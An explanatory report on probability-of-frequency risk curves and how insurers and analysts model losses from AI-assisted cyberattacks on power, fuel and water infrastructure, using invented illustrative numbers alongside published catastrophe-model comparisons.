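# Building a probability-of-frequency risk curve for AI-enabled harm

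## What is a risk curve, and what does a family of curves add?

A risk curve is a graph that shows how often losses of different sizes occur. The horizontal axis shows the size of a loss, and the height of the curve at any point is the average number of events per year that cause a larger loss. The curve falls from left to right because fewer events exceed larger losses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published risk curves for reactor accidents in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Civil engineers draw them for dams and floods, and insurers use similar curves for hurricanes and earthquakes.

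Researchers have recently begun to apply the method to harm that people do with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). One example is cyberattacks on infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines and water systems, by attackers who use AI systems to find weaknesses, write malicious code or run more attacks at once. Nobody knows the true frequencies, because there are few records of very large attacks and AI systems change from month to month. The probability-of-frequency method, which comes from nuclear safety work of around 1980, represents this uncertainty with a family of curves instead of a single one. Each curve is weighted by the probability that it is the right one.

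### Scenarios, likelihoods and losses

The method is based on Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), they argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. A scenario, its likelihood and its loss make a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes risk in terms of the chances that losses exceed different levels, citing the 1981 paper.

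Turning triplets into a curve takes only sorting and adding. The table below illustrates this with four invented scenarios and invented numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Scenario (illustration) | Loss per event | Events per year | Sum from the bottom up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A water utility loses its billing and control systems for a week | $20 million | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| A fuel pipeline shuts down | $200 million | 0.045 | 0.05 |
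| Power fails across one region for days | $2 billion | 0.0045 | 0.005 |
| Power fails across several regions for weeks | $20 billion | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

With the scenarios in order of loss, the analyst starts at the bottom row and adds frequencies on the way up. The result is the exceedance frequency, F(x): the expected number of events per year that each cause a loss greater than x. To find F at $1 billion, add the two power failures, 0.0045 + 0.0005 = 0.005 events per year, or one every 200 years on average. (Kaplan and Garrick count losses of x or more, per trial, where F(x) counts losses greater than x, per year. The "or more" matters only exactly at a step.)

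These sums form a staircase when plotted. Kaplan and Garrick regard the staircase as an approximation to a smooth curve, because each scenario is a category. For example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, each with a slightly different loss. Analysts usually plot both axes on logarithmic scales, which makes the smooth curve bend downward. The curve levels off on the left at the frequency of any damage at all and drops away on the right at the largest possible loss.

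The whole curve is worth keeping because it distinguishes frequent small losses from rare large ones, which a single average does not. Multiplying each frequency by its loss and adding the results gives the expected annual loss, which equals the area under the curve. In the illustration, it is $37 million a year. The water utility and the regional power failure each contribute $9 million a year, so they are equal risks by this measure, though the first is a nuisance that happens about every other year and the second is a disaster that most people would never experience. TU Delft's textbook page *Risk Curve* gives a similar example with deaths, in which an accident that kills 10 people once in 100 years adds as much to the mean as one that kills 100 people once in 1,000 years. Kaplan and Garrick thought the slogan "risk is probability times consequence" was misleading for this reason.

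Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that any list of scenarios is finite and may leave some out. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a row labelled "other" and estimating its likelihood from the available evidence. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the row has happened yet, since any scenario that had happened would have its own row. This is a fair answer for a type of power plant that has operated for decades. It is much weaker for AI-assisted attacks, because a scenario that depends on a capability AI systems gained a few months ago has been possible only since then.

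### Frequency and probability

So far "likelihood" has covered two different ideas, which Kaplan and Garrick separate. A frequency is the outcome of a repeated trial, a number that someone could in principle count, even if the trials take place only in a thought experiment. A probability is a number that expresses a degree of belief, based on a state of knowledge. They define its scale with a lottery basket that holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you have that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower, and you can use the same scale for events that happen only once.

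A coin shows how the two ideas combine. The probability of heads on the next toss is a single number, while a forecast of the fraction of heads in the next 10,000 tosses is a spread of probability over the possible fractions. Suppose one coin is fresh from the mint and another has been weighted, but nobody knows which way. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both. But the forecast for 10,000 tosses has a narrow peak at one half for the new coin and two separate peaks, one on each side of one half, for the weighted coin. The average of each forecast gives the probability of heads on the next toss, but that probability alone is not enough to work out the forecast.

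Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, later distinguished three formats for expressing likelihood. Frequency suits a situation that repeats. Probability suits a single event, such as a mission to Mars. Probability of frequency suits a situation that repeats, or that one can imagine repeating, when nobody has counted how often the outcome occurs. He thought this last format was by far the most useful. It fits attacks on infrastructure fairly well. Nobody can run the same year thousands of times, with the same attackers, defences and AI systems, and count the billion-dollar losses, but it makes sense to suppose that such a count would give some number. The format is less suited to an outcome that may happen once or never, such as people permanently losing control of an AI system.

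### From one curve to a family

Kaplan and Garrick went beyond the single curve because, in their experience, somebody always asks how confident you are in it. They note that the committee under H. W. Lewis that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study made the uncertainty of the study's curves its main criticism. The question is confusing if the heights on the curve are already probabilities, because it is then about confidence in one's confidence. It has a plain meaning if the heights are frequencies, since these have true but unknown values. One can then distribute probability over the curves that might be the true one. This is their second-level definition of risk. In the triplets, a probability distribution over the scenario's frequency φᵢ replaces the single likelihood: R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)}. On the graph, a family of curves replaces the single curve.

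Suppose, again as an illustration and not an estimate, that the experts disagree only about whether an intruder who gets into a grid operator's office network can usually reach the equipment that controls the power. If intruders usually cannot, the frequencies in the first table hold and form the lower curve, which has a weight of 80%. If they usually can, attacks do damage more often, and the frequency of large losses rises the most. These frequencies form the higher curve, which has a weight of 20%. The mean curve is the weighted average of the two frequencies at each loss size.

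| Loss greater than (illustration) | Lower curve, weight 80% | Higher curve, weight 20% | Mean curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.5 per year | 1.0 per year | 0.6 per year |
| $100 million | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| $1 billion | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| $10 billion | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.0016 |

A reader can compare the curves in the family by drawing a vertical line at a chosen loss. At $1 billion, the line meets the lower curve at 0.005 events per year and the higher curve at 0.03. Only the higher curve is above 0.01, or once a century, so there is a 20% probability that such losses occur more often than once a century. The frequency describes attacks and power grids, while the probability describes what the experts know about that frequency.

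A real analysis has hundreds or thousands of curves, and analysts usually mark percentiles of frequency at each level of harm. The analyst is 90% confident that the true frequency at $1 billion is no higher than the value shown there on the 90th-percentile line.

### Chance and ignorance

The graph now shows two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in outcomes when the underlying rates are fixed. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the rates or the model, which evidence can reduce. Abrahamsson (2000), in *Treatment of Uncertainty in Risk Based Regulations and Standards for Risk Analysis*, illustrates the difference with an example from the statistician E. Hofer. One die is rolled repeatedly, while another lies still under a cover. Both numbers are uncertain, but the covered die already shows a definite face, and lifting the cover would reveal it. Each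 curve in a family describes aleatory uncertainty, like that of the rolling die, and the spread between the curves describes epistemic uncertainty, like that of the covered die.

Uncertainty of the covered-die kind can be large. Abrahamsson describes an exercise from 1988–1990 in which eleven teams from different European countries each analysed the same ammonia storage facility. Their risk estimates varied greatly. Because the plant and its true accident rates were the same for every team, the differences came from the analysts' data, models and assumptions. Any one team could have drawn a single risk curve, but that curve would not have shown this variation.

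Whether an uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends partly on the model. The National Research Council's *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000) gives the example of river floods, which hydrologists treat as random but a good enough model of the atmosphere might one day forecast. Similarly, an insurer can treat a gang's attack on a particular pipeline next year as a chance event, even though the gang chooses its targets. An analyst has to decide which uncertainties to treat as chance and should state that decision.

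Distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty matters in practice because chance variation averages out over time, while an error in the estimated rate does not. High river flows in one year balance low flows in another, as the National Research Council points out, but an analyst who sets the average flow too high repeats that error in every year of the calculation.

### From a yearly rate to a chance in t years

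A frequency is not yet the probability that something happens by a given date. The usual bridge is the Poisson process, a model in which events arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate. Divide t years into a large number n of short slices. At rate F, the chance of an event in any one slice is about Ft/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without an event is (1 − Ft/n)ⁿ. As the slices shrink, this approaches exp(−Ft). The probability of at least one event in t years is therefore

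1 − exp(−Ft).

People commonly call a loss with F = 0.01 per year a 1-in-100-year loss. The chance of at least one such loss is just under 1% in a single year, 9.5% over ten years, and 63% over a hundred years. There is a 37% chance that a century passes with no such loss, and a 26% chance that it has two or more.

"1 in 100 years" is shorthand for a rate of about 1% a year under present conditions. It does not mean that the loss is a hundred years away, that one is due after ninety-nine quiet years, or that another cannot follow soon after. In a Poisson process, the chance for the coming year is the same whatever happened in the last one. The phrase also does not assume that the rate will hold for a century, which would be a strange assumption for attacks that involve AI.

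The annual rate of losses and the probability of at least one loss in a year differ noticeably when the rate is high. On the higher curve of the illustration, losses above $10 million have a frequency of 1.0 per year, but the chance of at least one in a year is 63%, not 100%. This conversion assumes that losses occur independently, which may not hold, because attackers copy each other and reuse the same flaws, and one cause can set off many losses at once. Insurers mostly work with annual probabilities, using an occurrence curve for the year's largest single loss and an aggregate curve for the year's total.

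### What disappears in a single curve

A family of curves is the most elaborate of several ways to treat uncertainty, and a simpler one is often enough. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) sets out six levels. The middle column below follows the summary in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), and the last column applies each level to the invented example.

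| Level | What the analyst produces | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard, without numbers | The four scenarios |
| 1 | The worst case | $20 billion |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound for the people most exposed | $2 billion, for customers of one regional grid |
| 3 | A single best estimate, such as the mean | About $71 million a year, averaged over both curves |
| 4 | One risk curve that merges all uncertainties | The mean curve |
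| 5 | A family of risk curves | The lower and higher curves, with their weights |

Abrahamsson's summary of the same scheme describes level 2 slightly differently, as the worst that one can reasonably expect, and doesn't mention exposed groups. He also notes that the low levels are sometimes enough. Naming the hazard is enough if a precaution is cheap and the decision clear, and a worst case is enough if it settles the decision by itself. Touzet and colleagues recommend the upper levels for high-stakes decisions about AI. Published work has partly reached those levels. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) plots a distribution of epistemic uncertainty over the mean annual risk for each of nine attack scenarios. The mean is a level 3 number, so each distribution shows uncertainty about a single number rather than a whole curve.

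Going from level 5 back to level 4 means averaging the family of curves into one, and for some purposes this loses nothing that matters. Kaplan and Garrick point out that, for a single trial, the expected frequency at any loss is the probability at that loss. Someone pricing a bet on next year's rare losses can therefore use the mean curve alone.

For most other purposes, averaging the curves loses important information. At $1 billion, the mean curve in the illustration shows a frequency of exactly once a century, while the two curves behind it show once in 200 years and about once in 33. The mean curve would pass through the same point if all the experts had agreed on once a century. Touzet and colleagues criticize level 4 because someone who has only the merged curve cannot separate natural variability from gaps in knowledge.

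The minority view also accounts for a growing share of the mean as losses increase. The higher curve has a fifth of the weight, but it contributes 60% of the mean frequency at $1 billion and 75% at $10 billion. A reader who sees only the mean curve might well mistake its high-loss end for a consensus, when it mostly reflects one contested belief about office networks and control equipment.

The mean rate also gives wrong answers over several years. With a mean rate of 0.01 per year, the Poisson formula gives a 9.5% chance of at least one loss above $1 billion in ten years, and a 0.47% chance of two or more. Calculating these chances separately for each curve and then averaging them gives 9.1% and 0.84%. The chance of two or more losses nearly doubles because, if the higher curve is right, it applies in all ten years, which makes repeated losses more likely. This matters most to anyone who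 holds reserves against a run of losses.

A family of curves can also be updated as evidence arrives. Kaplan and Garrick use Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the weight of each curve by the probability of the new evidence if that curve is right, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. If exactly one loss above $1 billion occurs next year, the weight of the higher curve rises from 20% to 59%, and the mean frequency of such losses doubles to about once in 50 years. If instead ten years pass without one, the weight falls only to 16%, and the mean frequency falls by less than a tenth. The mean curve alone can't be updated this way because it has no weights to change. Nor would either outcome change the estimate if every curve in the family gave the frequency of such losses as once a century.

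## How do insurers build loss curves for cyber catastrophes?

Insurers get their loss curves from catastrophe models, computer programs that simulate many possible years and record the losses in each. Firms such as CyberCube, Guidewire and Moody's now sell these models for cyber catastrophes, which are single events that hit many insured companies at once. The resulting curves are the closest thing in commercial use to a risk curve for AI-assisted attacks, although a model normally produces one curve rather than a family of curves.

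### From a catalogue of events to a table of losses

A catastrophe model starts with a catalogue of simulated events and an annual rate for each. A cyber catalogue might include malware that spreads through a common operating system, or a long outage at a cloud provider that rents computing to thousands of companies. Each event also has a footprint, the set of companies it affects. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that an update to CyberCube's model revised its scenario descriptions, event frequencies, footprints and loss calculations.

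Cyber events are harder to list than storms. Moody's *Cyber Is Uncertain, Probabilistic and Chaotic* points out that moving a hurricane's landfall by a hundred yards barely changes an insurer's losses, so a limited set of storms can represent all the others. But every piece of software can fail or be attacked in its own way, and the company estimates that a list of fixed cyber scenarios would need billions of entries. Moody's has an interest in this argument because it sells an alternative to such lists, but the difficulty is real. Modellers have to group events into classes, and they have little data for deciding which classes matter.

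The insurer then supplies its exposure, which is a list of the companies it covers and their revenue, industry, country and policy terms. For each event, the model identifies the affected companies and estimates the damage to each. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* describes an open platform for catastrophe models that draws each loss at random from a probability distribution of damage, then applies the policy terms.

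Suppose the $200 million pipeline shutdown in the invented example costs the pipeline operator $120 million, a fuel distributor $50 million and an airline $30 million. Each company has a policy that pays for losses above the first $10 million, up to a limit of $50 million. The insurer pays them $50 million, $40 million and $20 million, or $110 million in total. The other $90 million, almost half of the damage, does not appear in the insurer's losses. Anyone who uses an insurer's curve to study harm to society has to add such uninsured losses back.

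Much of the modelled cost is business interruption, the income that companies lose while their systems are down. CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter studied a hypothetical US portfolio and found that business interruption made up 92% of the insured cost of a long outage at a major cloud provider, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

The results go into an event loss table, where each row lists one event's annual rate, average loss and usually the spread around that average. The four invented scenarios, from the water utility to the multi-region power failure, form a very small event loss table. An analyst can calculate F(x) from such a table with the same addition as before.

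### From events to simulated years

Insurance contracts usually run for a year, so insurers also need to know how much they might lose in a whole year. For each simulated year, the program draws the number of events, chooses which ones occur in proportion to their rates, and draws a loss for each. The resulting list of years and their losses is called a year loss table. In the invented example, the four rates add up to 0.5 events per year, and nine out of ten events are shutdowns of a water utility. If the program draws the number of events from a Poisson distribution, 61% of the simulated years contain no event.

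A 2009 slide from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries gives a toy example with ten simulated years. The losses have no units, but they could be millions of dollars.

| Simulated year (toy example) | Losses in the year | Largest loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 30 |
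| 7 | 25, 20 | 25 | 45 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 10, 5 | 10 | 15 |

The occurrence curve gives the annual probability that the largest single loss exceeds a given amount. At 15, this probability is 20%, because the largest loss is greater than 15 in two of the ten years (4 and 7). The aggregate curve gives the annual probability that the year's total exceeds a given amount. At 15, this is 30%, because the totals for years 4, 6 and 7 are greater than 15. The exceedance frequency counts each loss above a given amount separately, even if several occur in the same year. Three losses in the ten years are greater than 15, so F(15) is 0.3 per year.

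| Amount exceeded (toy example) | Exceedance frequency, events per year | Occurrence curve | Aggregate curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 70% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 70% |
| 15 | 0.3 | 20% | 30% |
| 18 | 0.2 | 10% | 20% |
| 25 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 10% |

Year 6 shows why insurers need both the occurrence curve and the aggregate curve. It has three losses of 10 each, so it looks ordinary on the occurrence curve, but its total of 30 makes it the second-worst of the ten years. The loss with a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded in a year is 18 on the occurrence curve and 30 on the aggregate curve. At 18, the exceedance frequency is higher than the probability on the occurrence curve because year 7 has two losses above that amount, which count as two events but only one year.

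If events are independent, the occurrence curve follows from the exceedance frequency by the Poisson formula, 1 − exp(−F(x)). The documentation of Aggregate, a software package for actuaries, gives the matching formulas for the loss at a chosen return period of n years. If λ is the event rate and q(p) is the loss at percentile p of the losses per event, the n-year loss is

- q(1 − 1/(λn)) when n refers to a frequency of 1/n per year, and
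- q(1 + log(1 − 1/n)/λ) when n refers to an annual probability of 1/n.

With λ = 0.5, as in the invented example, the 1-in-100-year loss is the 98th percentile by either formula. The 1-in-4-year loss is the 50th percentile by frequency but only the 42nd by probability. Only a frequency can describe losses that happen more than once a year. The aggregate curve generally can't be calculated with such simple formulas, because it depends on how the losses within a year add up. This is a large part of why modelers simulate years.

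Both curves correspond to contracts that insurers buy from reinsurers, the companies that insure them. An occurrence contract pays when one event costs more than an agreed amount, and an aggregate contract pays when the year's total does. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* (2026) reports growing use of both types in cyber reinsurance, although contracts that share a fixed percentage of all losses still dominate. To interpret a quoted loss, readers need to know which curve it comes from. CyberCube and Guy Carpenter (2019) put the 1-in-100-year insured loss from cyber catastrophes in the United States at $14.6 billion. This figure is a total for the year that could come from one event or several, so it belongs on an aggregate curve and should not be read as the cost of a single attack.

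### What more simulation cannot reveal

Catastrophe modellers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in these tables. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries defines primary uncertainty as uncertainty about whether an event happens and how big it is physically. Secondary uncertainty is about the size of the loss once a particular event has happened. The simulation represents the first by drawing events and the second by drawing a loss for each event.

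Secondary uncertainty can change a curve a great deal. Suppose a pipeline shutdown costs $100 million nine times out of ten and $1.1 billion the tenth time, when repairs go badly, instead of $200 million every time. The average is still $200 million and the rate of shutdowns is still 0.045 per year. But one shutdown in ten now costs more than $1 billion, which adds 0.0045 events per year above that level. On the lower of the two invented curves, the frequency of losses above $1 billion nearly doubles, from 0.005 to 0.0095 per year. A model that used only the average loss for each event would leave out this increase.

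Both kinds of draw take the event rates as given, so they are usually forms of aleatory uncertainty. Doubt about the rates themselves is epistemic, and simulating more years doesn't reduce it. At the mean rate of 0.01 per year in the invented example, 10,000 simulated years contain about 100 losses above $1 billion, give or take 10. A million simulated years contain about 10,000, give or take 100, which reduces the sampling error in the simulated frequency to about 1%. The curve looks smooth, but the experts whose estimates it uses are still split between a rate of 0.005 and a rate of 0.03.

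A modeller can include this doubt in the simulation by drawing the rates first, using the lower set in 80% of the simulated years and the higher set in 20%. This hardly changes the occurrence curve. The annual chance of at least one loss above $1 billion is 0.990%, compared with 0.995% when every year uses the mean rate. The year loss table now includes the doubt, but a reader cannot see it in the curve. To show it, the modeller has to record which set of rates produced each simulated year and then draw a separate curve for each set. This produces the family of curves again and requires little more than an extra column in the table.

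Verisk's *Understanding Uncertainty* defines primary uncertainty more broadly, as uncertainty in the event catalogue, which could include uncertainty about the event rates. Under either definition, a model that runs one catalogue with one set of rates leaves out uncertainty about those rates.

Insurers know that a single loss curve doesn't capture all the uncertainty. The reinsurer TransRe (2015) warns that aleatory and epistemic uncertainty always remain, along with what it calls implementation uncertainty, which comes from the user's data and choice of settings. It considers catastrophe models stronger at relative comparisons, such as one year against the next, than at absolute figures. This is mildly encouraging for estimating the uplift from AI, because running the same model with and without AI is a relative comparison. Errors that change both results by the same proportion would cancel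 out of the ratio but remain in the dollar amounts. In Australia, the Actuaries Institute's *The Use of Catastrophe Model Results by Actuaries* (2024) devotes a section to understanding and documenting uncertainty and includes a sample table for doing so.

### Preparing for a sudden change in the threat

Cyber models have some ways to handle rates that may be wrong or about to change. CyberCube released version 6 of its catastrophe model, Portfolio Manager, in July 2025 (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2025, *CyberCube releases latest version of catastrophe model, PMv6*). The model's "High" frequency mode simulates a period when attacks are easier to launch or attackers are less worried about causing visible disruption.

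CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) argues that both conditions may now hold. Claude Mythos is an AI model from Anthropic that is unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software, and Anthropic initially gave a preview only to selected technology and security firms. CyberCube worries that attackers could gain similar abilities in the middle of a policy year, before insurers can raise their prices.

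The post expresses the danger through the loss ratio, which is the claims an insurer has to pay divided by the premiums it earns. An insurer that earns $100 million in premiums and pays $60 million in claims has a loss ratio of 60%. A 10-point rise would take it to 70%, or another $10 million in claims. CyberCube gives these chances that the loss ratio will rise above the insurer's plan in a given year because of more frequent or more costly losses:

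| Rise in loss ratio above plan | Chance, according to CyberCube |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 25% |
| 20 points | 10% |
| 30 points | Low single digits |

Falling insurance prices could make such rises even more likely. These figures come from the settings of the vendor CyberCube's own models, and the post does not explain how the company chose those settings.

The post's only historical comparison is to 2019, when loss ratios across the US cyber insurance industry rose by an average of 30 points, according to National Association of Insurance Commissioners data cited by CyberCube. CyberCube links the rise to BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and to the spread of ransomware that criminals could rent. Insurers didn't grasp the full extent of the rise until early 2020, when the annual accounts came out.

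One bad year is a weak test of the forecast. If the chance of a 30-point rise is 3% a year, about a quarter of all ten-year periods should contain at least one. The events of 2019 are compatible with a 3% annual chance, but also with a chance two or three times as high.

A family of curves needs a probability for each curve. The "High" mode produces a second curve, but the post gives no probability for it, so insurers have to decide for themselves how much weight to give it. The probabilities in the table of chances combine ordinary bad luck with the possibility that the threat has changed. Both the mode and the table would be much more useful to insurers if CyberCube published the probability that "High" is the right mode for the coming year.

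Actuaries' published advice in 2026 was cautious. Weiss wrote in *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, published in a Casualty Actuarial Society magazine, that actuaries "may consider revisiting frequency assumptions" both in general and within catastrophe models. He singled out cases in which many companies depend on one supplier, such as Amazon or Microsoft for cloud services. He proposed no new frequency estimate, and he noted that opinions differ on whether Mythos is a step change and whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. He supports the claim that AI lowers the barriers to attack by linking to CyberCube's post, so the article adds little independent evidence on that point.

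According to another CyberCube report, which Insurance Times (2026) covered in April, insurers currently seem to treat AI as a multiplier of existing risks, not as a separate class of risk. This is convenient because modelers can keep the same catalogue of events and only increase their rates, but it misses any event that isn't already in the catalogue.

### Asking experts about events without precedent

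Estimates of the rates and footprints of the largest events rely heavily on judgement because there is so little history. Johansmeyer (2024), in *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role in Closing the Cyber Insurance Protection Gap*, reports only sixteen systemic cyber events since 1999, with a combined inflation-adjusted economic loss of about $260 billion. If those events were independent, sixteen would be enough to estimate their average rate to within roughly a quarter either way, but they provide very little evidence about how often an event ten times as costly would happen. Johansmeyer interviewed five people with experience of building cyber models, most of whom still worked for firms that sell such models, and the lack of precedent was one of the main themes.

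CyberCube and the reinsurer Munich Re have tried to fill the gap with surveys. Their *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* summarizes the answers of 93 cybersecurity experts from a range of industries to questions about widespread malware and cloud outages. According to their July 2025 press release, it is the third survey of its kind, and CyberCube built the results into version 6 of Portfolio Manager.

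Most of the experts thought that a severe malware event could infect a quarter of all systems worldwide, with only 15% fully compromised. They did not foresee an event that fully compromised more than half. Another attack on the scale of WannaCry or NotPetya, two pieces of malware that spread around the world in 2017, would not surprise them. They expected broad cloud outages to last hours or days, and considered outages of more than 72 hours unlikely but possible.

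The answers on losses are more directly useful to a modeller. Respondents estimated that a one-day outage of their most important cloud provider would cost about 1% of a year's revenue, or nearly four days' worth. Either the disruption outlasts the outage or it brings other costs, so a model that counted only the sales lost on the day would greatly underestimate the loss.

The experts also judged that patching software, dividing networks into segments and keeping backups could, when done well, cut a company's chance of being hit by widespread malware by 50% to 80%, and cut the financial impact by a similar amount. If the two effects multiply, a well-protected company's expected loss is between 4% and 25% of an unprotected company's. These two estimates alone produce a sixfold range, before accounting for uncertainty about how often such malware appears. The experts also thought that spreading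 critical applications over several regions of one cloud provider works well, but that using several providers does not, because they considered switching providers during an outage unfeasible.

The published findings mostly concern how far an event would spread and what it would cost. They don't include an annual rate for a severe malware event, which a risk curve needs just as much. They report majority views and points of agreement, but a family of curves would also need the disagreement, including how many of the 93 respondents gave much higher answers and how sure each of them was.

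### How far the models disagree

When different firms model the same companies, the differences between their results give a rough measure of the uncertainty that a single firm's curve doesn't show, much as in the exercise where eleven European teams analysed one ammonia plant. The most recent published comparison of cyber models is in Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025). Guy Carpenter built a portfolio to represent the global cyber insurance market, with $16.6 billion in premiums, and ran it through three leading models after aligning their settings as closely as it could.

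| Model | 1-in-50-year loss | 1-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube, version 5.5 | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence, version M7 | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's, version 8 | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

The highest estimate is 3.7 times the lowest for a 1-in-50-year loss and 2.3 times for a 1-in-200-year loss, though the dollar gap grows from $18 billion to $26 billion. In a 1-in-200-year loss, the industry would pay claims worth between 120% and 277% of its annual premiums.

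In the table, a loss of about $24 billion is close to a 1-in-50-year loss in CyberCube's model and a 1-in-200-year loss in Cyence's, and it is rarer still in Moody's. The models' probability estimates for the same loss therefore differ by a factor of at least four.

Guy Carpenter attributes the divergence mainly to differences in the average footprint of an event, and less to event frequency. In all three models, ransomware and other malware cause the largest share of losses. The estimates differ much more for cloud outages, which are about as severe as a malware catastrophe in CyberCube's model. They are closest for data theft, which has many past cases. This pattern is consistent with the divergence coming from a lack of evidence.

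Some of the disagreement between models comes from errors in the input data. RMS (2019), a modelling company that now belongs to Moody's, described a comparison at a London conference in which several firms modelled the same 46 US companies. With one outlying model excluded, the highest result was 4.1 times the lowest for the 1-in-100-year loss and 6.7 times the lowest for the 1-in-10,000-year loss. For one of the 46 companies, the assessments of annual revenue ranged from $750 million to $75 billion. A better theory of cyberattacks would not correct an input error of that size. RMS took part in the exercise and used the post to promote its own approach, but it had little reason to exaggerate the confusion in its own industry.

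Assessments differ on whether the models are converging. In 2023 Guy Carpenter found the results "gradually converging" (Carrier Management, 2023). A year later, its *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) ran the same sample of 50,000 insured companies through newer versions of the models and concluded that the losses were "not necessarily converging". Although Guidewire and CyberCube had observed the same year of cyberattacks, their tail estimates moved in opposite directions. Guidewire's fell after it removed some of the most severe events from its catalogue because it doubted that they were plausible. CyberCube's rose after it increased the number of companies that its largest events affect.

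The newer figures don't show convergence either. Guy Carpenter's previous study put the 1-in-200-year global loss between $15.6 billion and $33.4 billion, a ratio of 2.1. The range in the 2025 report is higher and slightly wider in proportion. The increase comes partly from growth in the amount of insurance and partly from new model versions. The industry had still not suffered a catastrophic cyber event.

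Using the three vendors' curves as a family would require weighting them, and even equal weights would be a judgement about the vendors. Three curves may also understate the real uncertainty. According to Guy Carpenter, all three vendors build their models on US data and extend them to other countries, and they learn from the same few events, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction. Even so, their estimates of the probability of a $24 billion loss in an ordinary insurance portfolio differ at least fourfold. The sixfold gap between the two invented curves at $1 billion is not unusually large by comparison.

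## How is a curve built for attacks on infrastructure before AI is counted?

To estimate how much AI adds to a risk, an analyst needs a baseline estimate of the risk when attackers get no significant help from AI. Analysts usually build this baseline with a frequency-severity model, which separately estimates how many damaging events happen in a year and how much each one costs. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) describes this model as standard in all lines of insurance but warns that cyberattacks violate several of its assumptions.

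The four scenarios in the earlier tables had fixed losses, but a real attack can cost any amount. From here on, the invented example uses a smooth curve with new numbers, which are also illustrative, not estimates.

### What counts as one event

In the illustration, an event is a deliberate cyberattack that disrupts the supply of power, fuel or water and costs the economy at least $10 million. The cost includes the operator's repairs and lost income, and the losses of its customers and suppliers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a cyber incident more broadly, to include actions that could have harmed a computer system but did not. That definition is too broad for a loss curve, which needs events with losses.

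Whether a real attack counts can depend heavily on the wording. In December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. If we assume that the outage lasted three hours and cost $10 per customer per hour, the loss was less than $7 million, and one of the best-known attacks on a power grid would be too small to count. In January 2024, hackers made a water tank overflow in the small town of Muleshoe, Texas, which was a real disruption but cost very little.

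In May 2021, ransomware infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution. The definition should cover this shutdown because the attack led to it, even though the attackers did not close the pipeline themselves. In April 2022, attackers aimed Industroyer2, malware that sends commands to electrical switchgear, at a Ukrainian energy company. Ukrainian officials reported that defenders had stopped it in time, so it counts as an attempt but not an event. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses both cases as precedents for its scenarios of sabotage against power grids.

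The analyst also has to decide how to count a campaign against many sites. Suppose one group uses the same software flaw to shut down ten water utilities in a week, at a cost of $30 million each. The analyst can record this as one event of $300 million or as ten events of $30 million. The total for the year is the same either way, but the curve has an event above $100 million only if the analyst counts the campaign as one event.

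Either choice is defensible if the event count and the cost per event use the same unit. Counting a campaign's ten victims as ten events, each with the campaign's full $300 million cost, would give $3 billion, which is ten times the true loss. This mistake is easy to make when the event count comes from a list of victims and the cost comes from a study of a whole campaign. The illustration counts campaigns.

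### How often attacks succeed

The event rate, λ, is the number of attempts per year times the probability that an attempt succeeds. In the illustration, ten groups are able and willing to attack infrastructure, and each makes four attempts a year, for a total of 40. To succeed, a group has to complete four steps:

| Step (illustration) | Chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded |
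|---|---|
| Get into the operator's office network | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights there | 50% |
| Reach the equipment that controls the supply | 40% |
| Cause a disruption that costs at least $10 million | 50% |

Multiplying the four chances gives 5%, so λ = 40 × 0.05 = 2 events per year. The multiplication is valid only if each chance is estimated for attacks in which the earlier steps worked. A group skilled enough to gain administrator rights is probably better than average at the next step too, so using the average for all attackers would make the result too low.

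*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* builds its baselines from the same parts: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of completing every step, and the damage. It uses historical rates where these exist and individual cases where they don't, and experts reviewed each model. Most of the statistics cover the two or three years before attackers used AI widely. Each new year of data includes more attacks in which AI helped, so it will become harder to estimate the risk without AI from recent attacks.

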